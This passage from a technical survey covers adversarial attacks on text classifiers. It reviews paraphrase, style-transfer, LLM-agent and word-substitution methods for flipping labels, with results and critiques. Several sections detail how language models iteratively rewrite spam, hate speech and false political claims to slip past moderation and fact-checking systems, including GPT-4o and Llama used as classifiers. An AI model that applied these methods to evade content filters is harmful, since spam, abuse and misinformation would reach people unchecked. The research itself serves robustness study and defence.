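The program's rules caused more errors and took less of the experts' time, but they needed checking. On average, the experts accepted 17 of the 20 sentiment rules and fewer than 9 of the 20 image-question rules, even though every rule had passed the program's own 90% test.

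The program uses the classifier's labels to find the rules. An attacker can then apply the rules to new texts without further queries, but even ten rules together flip only about a tenth of the predictions.

### Prescribing the sentence structure

*Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks* (Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues, 2018) introduces SCPN, a network designed to produce paraphrases that differ in structure. It rewrites a sentence to fit a given syntactic pattern.

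The training data came from ParaNMT-50M, a collection of more than 50 million sentence pairs. Its creators took a large set of English sentences with Czech translations and had a machine translate the Czech back into English, which gave each English sentence a machine-made partner. Iyyer and colleagues ran a parser over these pairs. A parser divides a sentence into nested phrases and writes the result as a bracketed sequence. For "She drove home." the sequence is

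(S(NP(PRP))(VP(VBD)(NP(NN)))(.))

S stands for sentence, NP for noun phrase and VP for verb phrase, and the innermost codes are parts of speech. During training, the network received the first sentence of a pair and the parse of the second, and learned to generate the second sentence.

At each step t, SCPN's decoder, an LSTM, computes

h_t = LSTM([w_{t−1}; a_t; z_t])

where w_{t−1} represents the previous word, a_t is a weighted average over the encoded original sentence, and z_t is a weighted average over the encoded target parse. The weights change at every step, so the decoder can use the part of the parse that corresponds to the next word. Without z_t, the network mostly copied the structure of its input and changed a word here and there.

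The user supplies only a template, the top two levels of the parse, because the full parse of a paraphrase isn't available before the paraphrase is written. In the example above, the template is a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase. A second network expands the template into a full parse, and SCPN generates the paraphrase from that parse. Iyyer and colleagues used the 20 most common templates in the training data. A filter removes outputs that share too few word sequences with the original or whose embeddings are too far from it.

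The paper gives several outputs for the sentence "you seem to be an excellent burglar when the time comes":

| Template in words | Output |
|---|---|
| Subordinate clause, comma, noun phrase, verb phrase | when the time comes, you'll be a great thief. |
| Quotation, then noun phrase and verb phrase | "you seem to be a great burglar, when the time comes." you said. |
| Question that opens with a modal verb | can i get a good burglar when the time comes? |
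| Noun phrase, preposition, two noun phrases, verb phrase | look at the time the thief comes. |

Iyyer and colleagues count only the last output as a failure. The third is also doubtful, because the speaker now asks for a burglar instead of describing the listener as one. SCPN forces the content into the template's syntax even when it doesn't fit, and it would produce the same four sentences for any victim classifier.

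### How often the paraphrases change a prediction

Iyyer and colleagues attacked LSTM classifiers on SST and on SICK, an entailment dataset of short, simple sentence pairs. For SICK they rewrote only the first sentence of each pair. They generated paraphrases from ten templates, drawn at random from the 20, and called a text "broken" if the classifier labelled the original correctly and at least one paraphrase incorrectly. They compared these paraphrases with the ten most probable outputs of plain back-translation through Czech. Crowd workers labelled 100 successful candidates from each method, and a candidate counted as valid if their label matched the original one. The last column below is the product of the broken and valid rates and is only a rough estimate.

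| Dataset | Method | Broken | Valid | Broken and valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | SCPN | 41.8% | 77.1% | 32% |
| SST | Back-translation | 20.2% | 68.1% | 14% |
| SICK | SCPN | 33.8% | 77.7% | 26% |
| SICK | Back-translation | 20.4% | 81.0% | 17% |

SCPN leads partly because its paraphrases are more varied. The ten most probable translations of a sentence differ mainly in a few words, so each adds little for the attacker. Iyyer and colleagues changed the search for outputs to make the translations more varied, but crowd workers then judged 49% of them not to be paraphrases.

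Some of SCPN's successful attacks are convincing. The classifier labeled "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" correctly but misclassified it when SCPN moved the last part to the front. In another case, SCPN dropped "moody" and "heartbreaking" from a review that praised a film for being both, which removed some of the evidence for the correct label.

In *Generating Syntactically Controlled Paraphrases without Using Annotated Parallel Pairs*, Huang and Chang (2021) train a model, SynPG, without paraphrase pairs. SynPG learns to rebuild a sentence from its parse and an unordered list of its words. The words carry most of the meaning, so after training the user can keep them and supply another parse to change the structure. During training, the model randomly drops 40% of the words, so it learns to supply words of its own. One template turns a sentence about a woman who does not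 keep pictures from her childhood into a question about why she doesn't, and another adds "perhaps" at the start.

SynPG needs only ordinary text for training, which helps in languages and subjects without paraphrase collections. However, crowd workers rated only 44% of its sentences as grammatical paraphrases, compared with 64% for back-translation. They rated 32% of SynPG's sentences as ungrammatical paraphrases and 24% as not paraphrases.

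### Retraining on paraphrases

All three teams added paraphrases to a classifier's training data and attacked the retrained classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues made theirs by applying the rules that at least 20 of their 26 experts had accepted. Iyyer and colleagues used SCPN's paraphrases, with plain back-translation for comparison. Huang and Chang added four SynPG paraphrases for each training text. In the table, MRPC and RTE are sentence-pair tasks that test paraphrase and entailment respectively.

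| Source | Added texts | Task | Accuracy before and after | Predictions changed before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ribeiro and colleagues | Rules | Film reviews | 77.9% → 78.7% | 12.6% → 3.4% |
| Ribeiro and colleagues | Rules | Image questions | 55.6% → 54.3% | 12.6% → 1.4% |
| Iyyer and colleagues | SCPN | SST | 83.1% → 83.0% | 41.8% → 31.4% |
| Iyyer and colleagues | SCPN | SICK | 82.1% → 82.7% | 33.8% → 19.8% |
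| Iyyer and colleagues | Back-translation | SST | 83.1% → 82.3% | 20.2% → 20.0% |
| Iyyer and colleagues | Back-translation | SICK | 82.1% → 82.0% | 20.4% → 11.2% |
| Huang and Chang | SynPG | SST-2 | 91.9% → 88.9% | 46.7% → 39.6% |
| Huang and Chang | SynPG | MRPC | 84.1% → 80.1% | 52.8% → 35.5% |
| Huang and Chang | SynPG | RTE | 63.2% → 60.7% | 58.3% → 33.9% |

Ribeiro and colleagues report large improvements from retraining with rules, but their test was easy because it applied the same handful of replacements to other sentences. Iyyer and colleagues also used one set of templates for both training and attack, and they warn that their result shows robustness only to those templates.

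Huang and Chang made the test harder by training classifiers on SynPG's paraphrases and attacking them with SCPN's. The classifiers still became more robust, but their accuracy on unchanged texts fell by 2.5 to 4 percentage points, which Huang and Chang call slightly worse. On SST-2, though, the classifier lost 3 points of accuracy on ordinary reviews to gain 7 points against one attack. Few operators would accept that trade unless they expected the attack often.

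### Why the same system can be blind or label-only

SCPN generates paraphrases without any information from the victim classifier, so an attacker who submits one without testing it is making a blind attack. But Iyyer and colleagues count a text as broken if any of its paraphrases succeeds, and an attacker can find the successful one only by reading the classifier's labels. Selecting paraphrases this way makes SCPN part of a label-only attack.

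Moraffah and Liu class SCPN and SynPG as blind and the method of Ribeiro and colleagues as label-only. All three generate paraphrases without a signal from the victim, so the division rests on how the papers describe using them. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a search that stops when the prediction changes, while Iyyer and colleagues describe generating a set of paraphrases and then counting the failures.

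An attacker's success rate can depend heavily on how they choose among paraphrases. At least one paraphrase succeeded for 41.8% of SST sentences. Suppose that ten paraphrases of every sentence had survived the filter and the attacker picked one at random. The attack would succeed on 4.2% of sentences if exactly one paraphrase worked for each of those sentences, and on 41.8% if all ten did. Iyyer and colleagues do not report where in this range their paraphrases fall.

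### Changing the style

In *Mind the Style of Text!*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2021) rewrote texts in the style of Shakespeare, tweets, the Bible, Romantic poetry and song lyrics. A sentiment or topic label should not depend on style, so a classifier that changes its prediction after the rewrite has probably made a mistake.

One attack uses an existing style-transfer model called STRAP, which works in two steps. A paraphrase model first rewrites the sentence in neutral wording. A second model, trained separately for each style, then rewrites the neutral version in the target style. It is trained on texts in that style, with a neutral paraphrase of each text as the input and the original as the output.

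The attack submits the rewritten versions one by one. If several are misclassified, it keeps the one whose sentence embedding is closest to the original's. If none is, it changes the random seed so that STRAP generates new versions in the same five styles, and continues until the query budget of 50 runs out.

In the paper's example, a reviewer calls a film about "hell houses", which are staged horror shows, an eye-opener for anyone who does not know about them. A classifier labels the original and four of the five rewrites positive, but it labels the tweet version negative. Qi and colleagues present the tweet version as fluent and unchanged in meaning. However, the rewrites differ in more than style, because the other four add "great" before "eye-opener", an extra cue that the tweet version lacks. All five also drop "houses" from "hell houses".

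Qi and colleagues attacked three classifiers based on pretrained language models, on sentiment (SST-2), hate speech and news topics. The table shows the attack success rates:

| Dataset | Attack | BERT | ALBERT | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | SCPN | 52.8% | 60.0% | 64.7% |
| SST-2 | Style transfer | 91.5% | 95.5% | 96.2% |
| Hate speech | SCPN | 6.6% | 7.6% | 1.4% |
| Hate speech | Style transfer | 51.3% | 59.0% | 31.0% |
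| AG News | SCPN | 33.0% | 30.9% | 51.0% |
| AG News | Style transfer | 58.4% | 80.7% | 89.5% |

Hate speech was the hardest target for both attacks. Qi and colleagues suspect that the classifiers rely on abusive words, which a paraphrase cannot easily remove without removing the abuse. If so, a low success rate is partly a sign that the paraphrases kept their true label.

On SST-2, human judges found that only 49.5% of the successful style transfers kept the sentiment of the original, compared with 43% for SCPN and 3% for the GAN attack. So about half of the successful attacks counted in the 91.5% rate against BERT may have changed the sentence's true label. Iyyer and colleagues had measured 77.1% for SCPN on similar sentences, possibly because their weaker classifier failed more often on harmless rewordings.

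SCPN's success rate also varies between papers. Against BERT, Moraffah and Liu report 63.4% for SCPN and 66.8% for SynPG on AG News, and 38.2% and 35.1% on IMDB. Qi and colleagues measured 33.0% for SCPN on AG News, even though they used labels to select among its outputs, whereas Moraffah and Liu describe it as blind. Selection can only raise the success rate when the paraphrases and classifier are the same, so the experiments must differ in something else, such as the number of paraphrases or how the victim was trained.

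According to *A Survey of Text Style Transfer* (2024), researchers have since combined style transfer with optimisation to widen the set of texts that a search algorithm can reach.

### Why more queries do not help with a fixed list

If a paraphrase system returns ten candidates for a text and none of them changes the label, the attack fails. A budget of 1,000 queries gives the same result as a budget of ten, because there are no more candidates to submit. Over a whole test set, the success rate therefore cannot exceed the share of texts with at least one misclassified paraphrase among their candidates.

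*OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (Lewoniewski, Stolarski and colleagues, 2024), an entry in a contest to fool misinformation classifiers, reports results for the OpenAttack library's version of SCPN on five tasks and two victim classifiers. The average number of queries was between 11.3 and 11.9 in all ten cases, while the share of changed predictions ranged from 38% to 94%. The attack apparently submits its whole list of candidates every time, since stopping at the first success should have taken fewer queries on the easy tasks. A word-substitution attack based on a genetic algorithm used between about 780 and 4,400 queries on the same tasks.

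The highest success rates in these results are misleading. On full-length news articles, SCPN changed 92% of BERT's predictions, but its output scored only 0.08 out of 1 for semantic similarity and 0.02 for character similarity. The low character score suggests the output was far shorter than the articles, as expected because SCPN writes single sentences.

An attacker can generate more candidates, but the extra ones tend to be worse. Ribeiro's program could accept paraphrases that score below the threshold τ, which are less likely to keep the meaning. SCPN could use rarer templates, which fit fewer sentences.

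The random seeds of Qi and colleagues remove the fixed end of the list. Let p be the probability that a fresh paraphrase of a given text is misclassified. If the paraphrases are independent, the chance of at least one success in q queries is

1 − (1 − p)^q

If each candidate independently has a probability p = 0.05 of fooling the classifier, the chance of at least one success is 40% after 10 queries and 92% after 50. Part of style transfer's lead over SCPN may therefore come from the number of attempts rather than from the change of style. Qi and colleagues allowed both attacks 50 queries, but SCPN with its default settings probably ran out of paraphrases after about a dozen. Comparing the attacks with equal numbers of candidates would separate the two effects.

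More paraphrases cannot help where p is close to zero, as it may be for a hateful comment whose abusive words remain in every rewrite. The formula also assumes that p stays the same from one query to the next, because the generator does not use failed candidates to improve later ones. Class probabilities would not change this by themselves. MAYA, a later paraphrase attack, uses them only to choose the best sentence from its list. Iyyer and colleagues suggested in 2018 that the victim model's outputs could guide the choice of template, so that each failure would affect what the network generates next. Some attacks with large language models now do something similar by including the returned label in the instructions for the next rewrite.

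## Rewriting by large language models that see the label

An attacker can prompt an instruction-following large language model with the original sentence, the rewrites that have already failed, the label the victim classifier assigned to each, and advice on what to try next. SCPN and back-translation cannot take the failed rewrites, their labels or the advice as input.

A paraphrase model draws every candidate from the same distribution P(x′ | x). With feedback, candidate number t + 1 comes from

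P(x′ | x, (x′₁, r₁), …, (x′ₜ, rₜ))

where x′ᵢ is an earlier rewrite and rᵢ is what the attacker learned about it. The chance that a rewrite fools the victim can now rise from one query to the next. It can also fall, if the model keeps returning to a bad idea. An attacker who gives the model the same prompt ten times is only sampling paraphrases, so feedback has to beat that.

The labels add little to the prompt when an attack succeeds as soon as the label changes, because every earlier query has returned the original label. The history is then a list of failed rewrites, and the model has to infer from their wording what to try next. If five formal rewrites have failed, for example, it might try slang. The labels in the history vary only if the attack also checks meaning, because a rewrite can then change the label, fail the check and stay in the history as a near miss.

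### Four cooperating models

Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, present an attack called Dynamic Deceptor, in which one language model plays four roles under different prompts:

1. The reasoning model explains why the text received its label. For a spam message, it might point to the phrase "free offer".
2. The red model turns this explanation into rewriting instructions for that particular text.
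3. The attacking model follows the instructions and writes a candidate.
4. The similarity checker scores the candidate against the original from 1 to 10.

After a failed attempt, the reasoning model explains the victim's latest prediction, but this explanation is a guess because the victim returns only a label. The red model receives the explanation, the similarity score and whether the victim was fooled, then revises its instructions. The attack stops when the victim mislabels the text and the similarity score reaches a threshold (6 if Llama-3-70B does the scoring, 7 if GPT-4o does), or after eight unsuccessful rounds.

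A simpler version, Static Deceptor, has no reasoning model or red model. After each round, the attacking model receives a standard message indicating whether the candidate fooled the victim and whether it was similar enough.

The victims were GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, prompted to act as classifiers. Sultana and colleagues used 100 spam text messages, 300 items from a second spam dataset, 100 hateful or offensive tweets, 100 severely toxic comments and 100 political statements rated "Pants on Fire" (blatantly false) in the fact-checking dataset LIAR. The goal of every attack was to get a harmful text classified as harmless. In the first four result columns below, the attacker used the same model as the victim. In the last column, GPT-4o attacked Llama.

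| Texts | Llama, dynamic | Llama, static | GPT-4o, dynamic | GPT-4o, static | GPT-4o against Llama, dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | 63.5% | 74.0% | 51.5% | 25.3% | 53.1% |
| Second spam set | 61.3% | 75.4% | 47.4% | 44.1% | 47.8% |
| Hateful or offensive tweets | 98.9% | 89.7% | 96.8% | 92.0% | 93.1% |
| Toxic comments | 86.0% | 60.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 53.0% |
| False statements (LIAR) | 100% | 100% | 65.5% | 63.1% | 60.9% |

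The paper reports a cap of eight rounds but no average number of queries. Many successes came in the early rounds, some before any feedback.

The highest rates are doubtful, because some of the instructions tell the attacking model to remove exactly what made the text harmful. One tweet called a woman by an insulting name and rated her out of ten. The red model wrote an instruction to keep the meaning but remove any hateful or offensive language, and the attacking model replaced the insult with "this person". The victim accepted the new tweet, as a human moderator might have. Sultana and colleagues acknowledge that the hateful and toxic texts tended to become milder when rewritten.

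This may also explain why the rewrites worked so well on other classifiers, since any reasonable classifier should accept a text that no longer contains an insult. Successful hate-speech rewrites passed a separate hate-speech classifier 100% of the time without further queries.

The drop from 100% to 60.9% on LIAR when GPT-4o replaced Llama as the attacker is also hard to interpret, because GPT-4o replaced it in the similarity checks as well as the writing. Llama's similarity checks were lenient and gave high scores to spam messages that Static Deceptor had cut down to fragments, which probably helps explain why the static version did better on spam.

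### Ten queries against a fact-checking pipeline

In *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, Bethany, Choo and colleagues attack systems that search for evidence about a claim, compare the claim with that evidence and return "true" or "false". The attacker sees this verdict but cannot tell whether a failed attack got past the search stage.

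The attack uses two agents, both run on GPT-4o. An attacker agent rewrites the claim according to a set of instructions. A prompt-optimisation agent then reads the failed rewrites and their results, and writes new instructions. The results consist of the victim's verdict and four checks on the rewrite:

- The cosine similarity between its embedding and the original's must be at least 0.61.
- Its BERTScore, which compares two texts word by word using a language model's vectors, must be at least 0.77.
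- GPT-4o must judge that the core assertion has not changed.
- The smaller GPT-4o-mini must judge that the text is coherent.

The attack stops when a rewrite passes all four checks and the victim misclassifies it, or after ten queries. According to the pseudocode, it submits every rewrite to the victim, even those that fail a check. Checking first would save queries but would not reveal which rewrites the victim misclassifies despite a failed check.

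The test set was 500 political claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, most of them false, and the attack aimed to reverse the verdict in either direction. Two of the victims, ICL and Verifact, combine Google searches with a language model. The third, Perplexity's Sonar model, searches the web in real time. The fourth, ClaimBuster, is an older system that looks for matching words. Bethany and colleagues compared three versions of the attack, each with ten queries:

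| Victim | Same instructions every time | Feedback on last attempt | Feedback on all attempts | Gain from full feedback (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICL | 20.1% | 25.0% | 30.4% | 10.2 |
| Verifact | 35.9% | 39.6% | 40.3% | 4.4 |
| Perplexity | 14.6% | 18.1% | 20.0% | 5.4 |
| ClaimBuster | 95.0% | 93.1% | 97.0% | 2.0 |

The ClaimBuster figures depend heavily on how Bethany and colleagues scored the system's answers. The system often said it had too little information about a reworded claim, and they counted that as an error.

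For comparison, Bethany and colleagues ran four attacks that change words or characters. None fooled the three newer systems more than 3.9% of the time. These attacks need probabilities, so they had to work on a stand-in model, while the agents queried the real victim. The paper cites several label-only word-substitution attacks but does not test any. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that rewriting whole sentences works better than replacing words.

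Successful rewrites averaged 132 to 159 characters, up from 103 for the originals, and were harder to read. They also contained more words such as "might", "reportedly" and "potentially". Such words can change whether a claim is true, since "the senator reportedly took the money" can be true when "the senator took the money" is false. Some of the victim classifiers' answers that were counted as errors may therefore be correct, although Bethany and colleagues treat the changes as stylistic. Three annotators judged 200 other pairs of claims to set the similarity thresholds, but nobody checked the successful rewrites.

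As a defence, Bethany and colleagues had GPT-4o simplify each text and remove ambiguous qualifiers before the victim classified it. This cut the attack's success rate against ICL from 30.4% to 10.6% and roughly halved it against Verifact and Perplexity. They did not test an attacker who adapted to the defence.

Sultana and colleagues reported much higher success rates on political statements, 61% to 100%, but the models they attacked did not search for evidence, and a single model's score was the only check that the rewrites kept the original meaning. According to the survey *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (2025), the field has no standard set of models, metrics and perturbation budgets.

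### Attackers who could see the confidence

Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, gave their attackers more information. The attackers targeted a classifier that labels short personal stories as truthful or deceptive with 78% accuracy. After each attempt, they saw the classifier's label and confidence, along with the results of all their earlier attempts.

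The attackers were 330 people recruited online and the language model Llama 3.3, which also made 330 attacks. Both had up to ten attempts to reverse the label of a story while keeping its meaning and staying within 20 words of its length. The classifier had labelled all these stories correctly with at least 80% confidence. Pfründer and colleagues later excluded 37 people who failed attention checks and 52 of the model's attacks because a rewrite was too short.

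An independent group then rated how realistically each rewrite followed from a three-sentence summary of the original story. On a five-point scale, the model's rewrites averaged 3.66, the originals 3.56 and the human rewrites 3.15. Pfründer and colleagues dropped the 70 lowest-rated human rewrites, which left 223 human attacks and 278 model attacks. The ratings are a weak test of whether a rewrite kept the original meaning, since it can leave out many details and still fit a three-sentence summary.

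| Direction | Humans succeeded | Llama succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Make a deceptive story look truthful | 52.7% | 90.6% |
| Make a truthful story look deceptive | 52.2% | 4.2% |

Humans were as good at making true stories look false as at making false stories look true, while the model almost always failed to make a true story look false. Pfründer and colleagues found that the model made much the same changes whatever the goal. Its rewrites added concrete detail and removed words about thinking, both changes associated with truthful accounts in theories of deception. Humans shifted these features in opposite directions depending on the goal. Two other language models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3, also reduced the classifier's confidence much more on deceptive stories than on truthful ones.

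In one example, the classifier labelled a story about breakfast with a niece as deceptive with 84% confidence. Llama's first rewrite lowered that confidence to 50.4%, almost at the decision boundary, but did not change the label. An attacker who saw only labels would not have known how close the rewrite came and might have abandoned it.

Unlike in hate speech detection, making the wording more polite or more detailed in this task also does not change the true label as long as the events stay the same, because whether a story is true depends on whether its events took place.

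### Do the answers help, or only the extra attempts?

In the deception study, Llama's success rate at making deceptive stories look truthful rose from 53.8% on the first attempt to 90.6% within ten attempts. This rise is not evidence that Llama learned from the feedback, because independent attempts with a 53.8% chance each would have succeeded on almost every story within ten. The actual rate is lower, presumably because some stories are harder than others.

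In the other direction, Llama made none of the truthful stories look deceptive on its first attempt, and 5 of 118 after up to ten attempts with exact confidence scores. A model that makes so little use of probabilities is unlikely to gain much from a label that never changes.

Pfründer and colleagues also asked Llama to paraphrase each story, without mentioning deception. One paraphrase per story made 35.4% of the deceptive stories look truthful to the classifier. The instruction to attack therefore raised first-attempt success by about 18 percentage points, before the model had received feedback on any rewrite.

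The experiment by Bethany and colleagues comes closest to measuring the value of feedback, because all three versions of their attack had the same query budget. Repeated attempts with unchanged instructions reached about two-thirds of the full attack's success rate against ICL, 73% of it against Perplexity and 89% against Verifact. If the runs are treated as independent samples of correctly classified claims, the standard error of each gain from feedback is about 3 points. The 10-point gain against ICL is then unlikely to be due to chance, the gain against Perplexity is borderline and the one against Verifact could easily be noise. Bethany and colleagues ran each version once. They claim that feedback helps most against the most robust victims, but Perplexity was the most robust, and feedback raised the success rate against it only about half as much as against ICL.

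Even the gain against ICL may not come from the victim's labels. The prompt-optimisation agent also saw the results of the meaning and coherence checks, which an attacker can run without querying the victim, so it may have learned to produce rewrites that pass them. The gain may also come from variety, since changing the instructions for any reason makes the rewrites more varied.

Sultana and colleagues did not test their attack without label feedback. Dynamic and Static Deceptor both receive this feedback, so comparing them shows how much the explanations and tailored instructions help. With GPT-4o, these doubled the success rate on spam text messages but added less than 5 points on the other four datasets. Differences that small may be noise, since the paper reports both 75% and 69% for what appears to be the same attack on toxic comments.

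*iFlip* (2026) studies a related task, in which language models edit a text until a classifier's label changes but need not preserve its meaning. When the model edited the first sentence of SNLI pairs, random feedback raised the success rate to 67.2%, from 50.8% with no feedback. It also helped on film reviews and news items, but slightly lowered success when the model edited the second sentence of SNLI pairs. Some of the benefit of feedback may therefore come simply from changing the prompt.

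A long history can also make it harder for a model to revise a text. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) examines models that get stuck repeating earlier drafts while revising a text to meet exact requirements, such as a set length. In a pilot with 60 such cases, the model stopped repeating drafts 10% of the time when it kept the full history and 66.7% of the time when the history was cleared. It still met the requirements in at most 5% of cases.

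In *MPCG* (2025), language models rewrite claims over three rounds from the viewpoints of different personas, and misinformation classifiers then label the results. The classifiers' performance fell most sharply after the first round and then levelled off, while the claims continued to drift from their original meaning.

A better test would give every version of the attack the same number of queries and the same meaning checks. One version would receive its earlier rewrites without the victim's answers, another would receive them with the real answers, and a third would receive them with shuffled answers. The test should also resubmit the original claims unchanged, because a pipeline that searches the live web may reverse its verdict by chance.

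### Training the attacker in advance

Bethany and colleagues considered reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's parameters to increase a reward, but decided that ten queries with yes-or-no answers provide too little information for it. *RL-ATTACK* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids both limits because its attacker sees probabilities and trains on other texts before the attack.

The attacker is a BERT model that proposes replacement words. During training, its reward is the drop in the victim's probability for the true label. In the attack, it finds the three most important words by deleting words, as TextFooler does, then tries up to 40 replacements for each. Chen and colleagues tested it on three sets of sentence pairs from SNLI and the similar but more varied MNLI. The attack reduced the victims' accuracy to between 0.8% and 2.0%, using 13 to 16 queries per text on average.

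Label-only word-substitution attacks reached 1.3% to 2.9% on the same sets with 1,000 queries. Chen and colleagues warn that this is not a like-for-like comparison, since those attacks have no access to probabilities. Chen and colleagues' own query counts also exclude the queries made during training.

Most of the success again comes without learning from the victim in advance. An untrained BERT in the same search reduced accuracy to between 2.1% and 5.7%, so training improved the result by only 1 to 4 points. The output also doesn't have to be grammatical. In one successful attack, the model replaced the full stop after "people" with the letter g.

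### Model calls, refusals and altered facts

Attacks with language models use few queries but many calls to the attacker's own models. Dynamic Deceptor makes about 32 calls if it runs for all eight rounds. With GPT-4o, it cost $0.07 per text on average, compared with $0.015 for the static version. The agentic attack cost $0.30 to $0.50 per claim and took 45 to 90 seconds. Bethany and colleagues found that it reached 60% to 75% of its final success rate within four rounds, so a lower limit on rounds would save money but reduce the success rate somewhat.

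Neither paper reports how often a model refused to write a candidate, but Sultana and colleagues noticed that the models avoided slang and abusive words. This limits the models' use for attacks on moderation, where a rewritten insult must still be insulting.

The models also changed facts. In one LIAR statement, a congressman "is responsible for" a federal loan guarantee to the failed solar company Solyndra. The rewrite says only that he "supported" it, a different claim that could be true. A short message asking the recipient to call about a customer service announcement became a notice about billing changes to a subscription that began on 1 February. The model kept the phone number but invented the subscription and its start date.

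In other spam messages, the model replaced links, phone numbers and email addresses with placeholders. Sultana and colleagues point out that a spammer could put the real details back by hand. But the result would be a new text, which the victim classifier might still label as spam.

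## Word-substitution searches that learn from label changes

The candidates in a word-substitution attack all share the same word positions, so what the attacker learns from a query about the seventh word of one candidate may also hold for the seventh word of the next. Rewrites from a paraphrase or language model lack these shared positions.

The attacker can learn only from texts whose labels vary, and labels rarely vary close to the original text. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2022) point out in *TextHacker* that when the classifier already mislabels a text, replacing a few words easily brings the correct label back. A swap with a 1% chance of changing the label gives the attacker 0.08 bits of information on average, while one with a 50% chance gives one bit, about twelve times as much.

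Some searches first find a misclassified text and then work back towards the original. Others start from the original and hide many of its words at once to find which words keep the label from changing. *PivotAttack* calls the first strategy "outside-in" and the second "inside-out".

### Working back from a random misclassified text

Maheshwary and colleagues take the synonyms of each word from its 50 nearest neighbours in a set of word vectors that place synonyms close together and antonyms far apart. The attack replaces one word after another with a random synonym until the label changes, and gives up once it has replaced 30% of the words. Several later methods start the same way but keep replacing words until the label changes. This random start produces poor sentences. *LeapAttack* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reports starting texts on MR with 39% of the words changed and a semantic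 similarity of only 0.18.

The attack then puts original words back. In this invented example, the random start has changed four words of the film review from the first section:

| Text submitted | Original words restored | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A balmy, comical film with a spotless lead portrayal. | none | negative |
| A warm, comical film with a spotless lead portrayal. | warm | negative |
| A balmy, funny film with a spotless lead portrayal. | funny | negative |
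| A balmy, comical film with a perfect lead portrayal. | perfect | positive |
| A balmy, comical film with a spotless lead performance. | performance | negative |
| A balmy, funny film with a spotless lead performance. | performance, funny | negative |
| A warm, funny film with a spotless lead performance. | performance, funny, warm | positive |

The attack first restores each word on its own, and only "perfect" brings back the correct label. It then restores the other three cumulatively, starting with the one that gives the highest similarity, and stops before the correct label returns. After six queries, two changed words remain. "Warm" could be restored alone but not together with the other two, so the result of testing a word holds only for the words around it at the time.

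### The genetic search

From this shortened list of changes, Maheshwary and colleagues run a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of misclassified versions (30 in their experiments) and combines them. Each round has three operations:

1. Selection draws two versions as parents, with probabilities proportional to exp(s), where s is a version's similarity to the original.
2. Crossover builds new versions by taking each word at random from one parent or the other. The search drops versions that regain the correct label or fall below the best similarity so far.
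3. Mutation picks a changed position in a new version and tries the original word there. If the correct label returns, it tries every synonym and keeps the most similar version that the classifier still mislabels.

Each query shows whether one version is misclassified. The search keeps the surviving versions but no record of which swaps failed, so it may test the same swap again in another version. A single mutation can take 51 queries, so a budget of 1,000 queries may cover fewer than 20 mutations. Selection also favors higher similarity only weakly, since a version with a similarity of 0.8 is only 1.2 times as likely to become a parent as one with 0.6.

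The search gets stuck in local optima, where no single change improves any version. All versions come from one random start and can change only the positions it changed, so a poor start limits the whole search. Maheshwary and colleagues found that restoring original words first reduces the problem. When they skipped that step in attacks on BERT, similarity fell from 0.89 to 0.81 on IMDB and the genetic search ran at least five times slower.

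The full attack reduced BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 7.4% on MR and from 90.0% to 1.1% on IMDB. Maheshwary and colleagues limited the number of rounds but not the number of queries. Ye and colleagues later found that the genetic search needed 1,905 queries per text on MR before it stopped improving, and more than 10,000 on IMDB and Yelp.

### Using word vectors to choose the next swap

Ye, Miao and colleagues, in *TextHoaxer* (2022), replaced the population with a single text. They describe its changes by a matrix P with one row per word. Row pᵢ is the vector of the replacement minus the vector of the original word, so it is zero where nothing has changed. The attack looks for the P that minimises

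L(P) = −λ₁ Sim(x, x′) + λ₂ Σ ‖pᵢ‖² + λ₃ Σ |γᵢ|

while the text stays misclassified. Here γᵢ is the magnitude of pᵢ, and the λs are fixed weights. The second term favours replacements close in meaning to the original words, and the third favours fewer replacements.

To choose a direction, TextHoaxer adds random noise to P and maps each resulting vector to the nearest synonym. It then substitutes these synonyms into the original text, largest change first, until the classifier's label is wrong. If the new text is more similar to the original than the current text is, P moves in the direction of the noise. Otherwise, it moves the opposite way. The queries determine only when to stop substituting, and the direction comes from the similarity scores.

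With 1,000 queries against BERT on MR, TextHoaxer reached a similarity of 67.3%, compared with 62.5% for the genetic search. But when human readers ranked the outputs of six attacks on 20 texts by similarity to the original, both methods had an average rank of 3.39. TextHoaxer can get stuck because a step in a random direction in the vector space may not lead to any new synonym, leaving no new candidate to test.

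LeapAttack, from largely the same group, samples real synonyms. It first restores original words until the text is close to the decision boundary. For each word that is still changed, it tries k synonyms and records μ = +1 if the label stays wrong and μ = −1 if the correct label returns. It then computes

g = (1 / (k − 1)) × Σ (μₗ − μ̄) dₗ

where dₗ is the vector from the current word to synonym l, and μ̄ is the average of the answers. The next replacement is the synonym whose direction is closest to g.

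Suppose three of five synonyms keep the wrong label, scoring +1 each, and two do not, scoring −1 each. The average score is 0.2, so each success gets a weight of 0.8 and each failure a weight of −1.2. The estimate g then points towards the successes and away from the failures. If all five answers agree, every weight is zero and the queries provide no direction, so the search has to stay near the boundary, where answers differ.

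The estimate leads further into the wrong class, not towards the original. Similarity presumably rises because the attack can restore more original words in the next round when the text is more firmly misclassified. LeapAttack carries only the current text from round to round, estimates g again each round and finally returns the most similar text it has found. It stopped improving after 750 queries on MR and 2,795 on IMDB, far fewer than the genetic search. Raising k from 3 to 10 changed similarity by less than one point on all five datasets, which suggests that the extra answers barely improve the choice of word.

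### How much comes from restoring original words

HQA-Attack, by Liu and colleagues, does more computation during restoration. After restoring each word, it recomputes all the similarities, because the ranking changes with the text, and then picks the best word to restore next. With ten changed words, this can take up to 55 queries.

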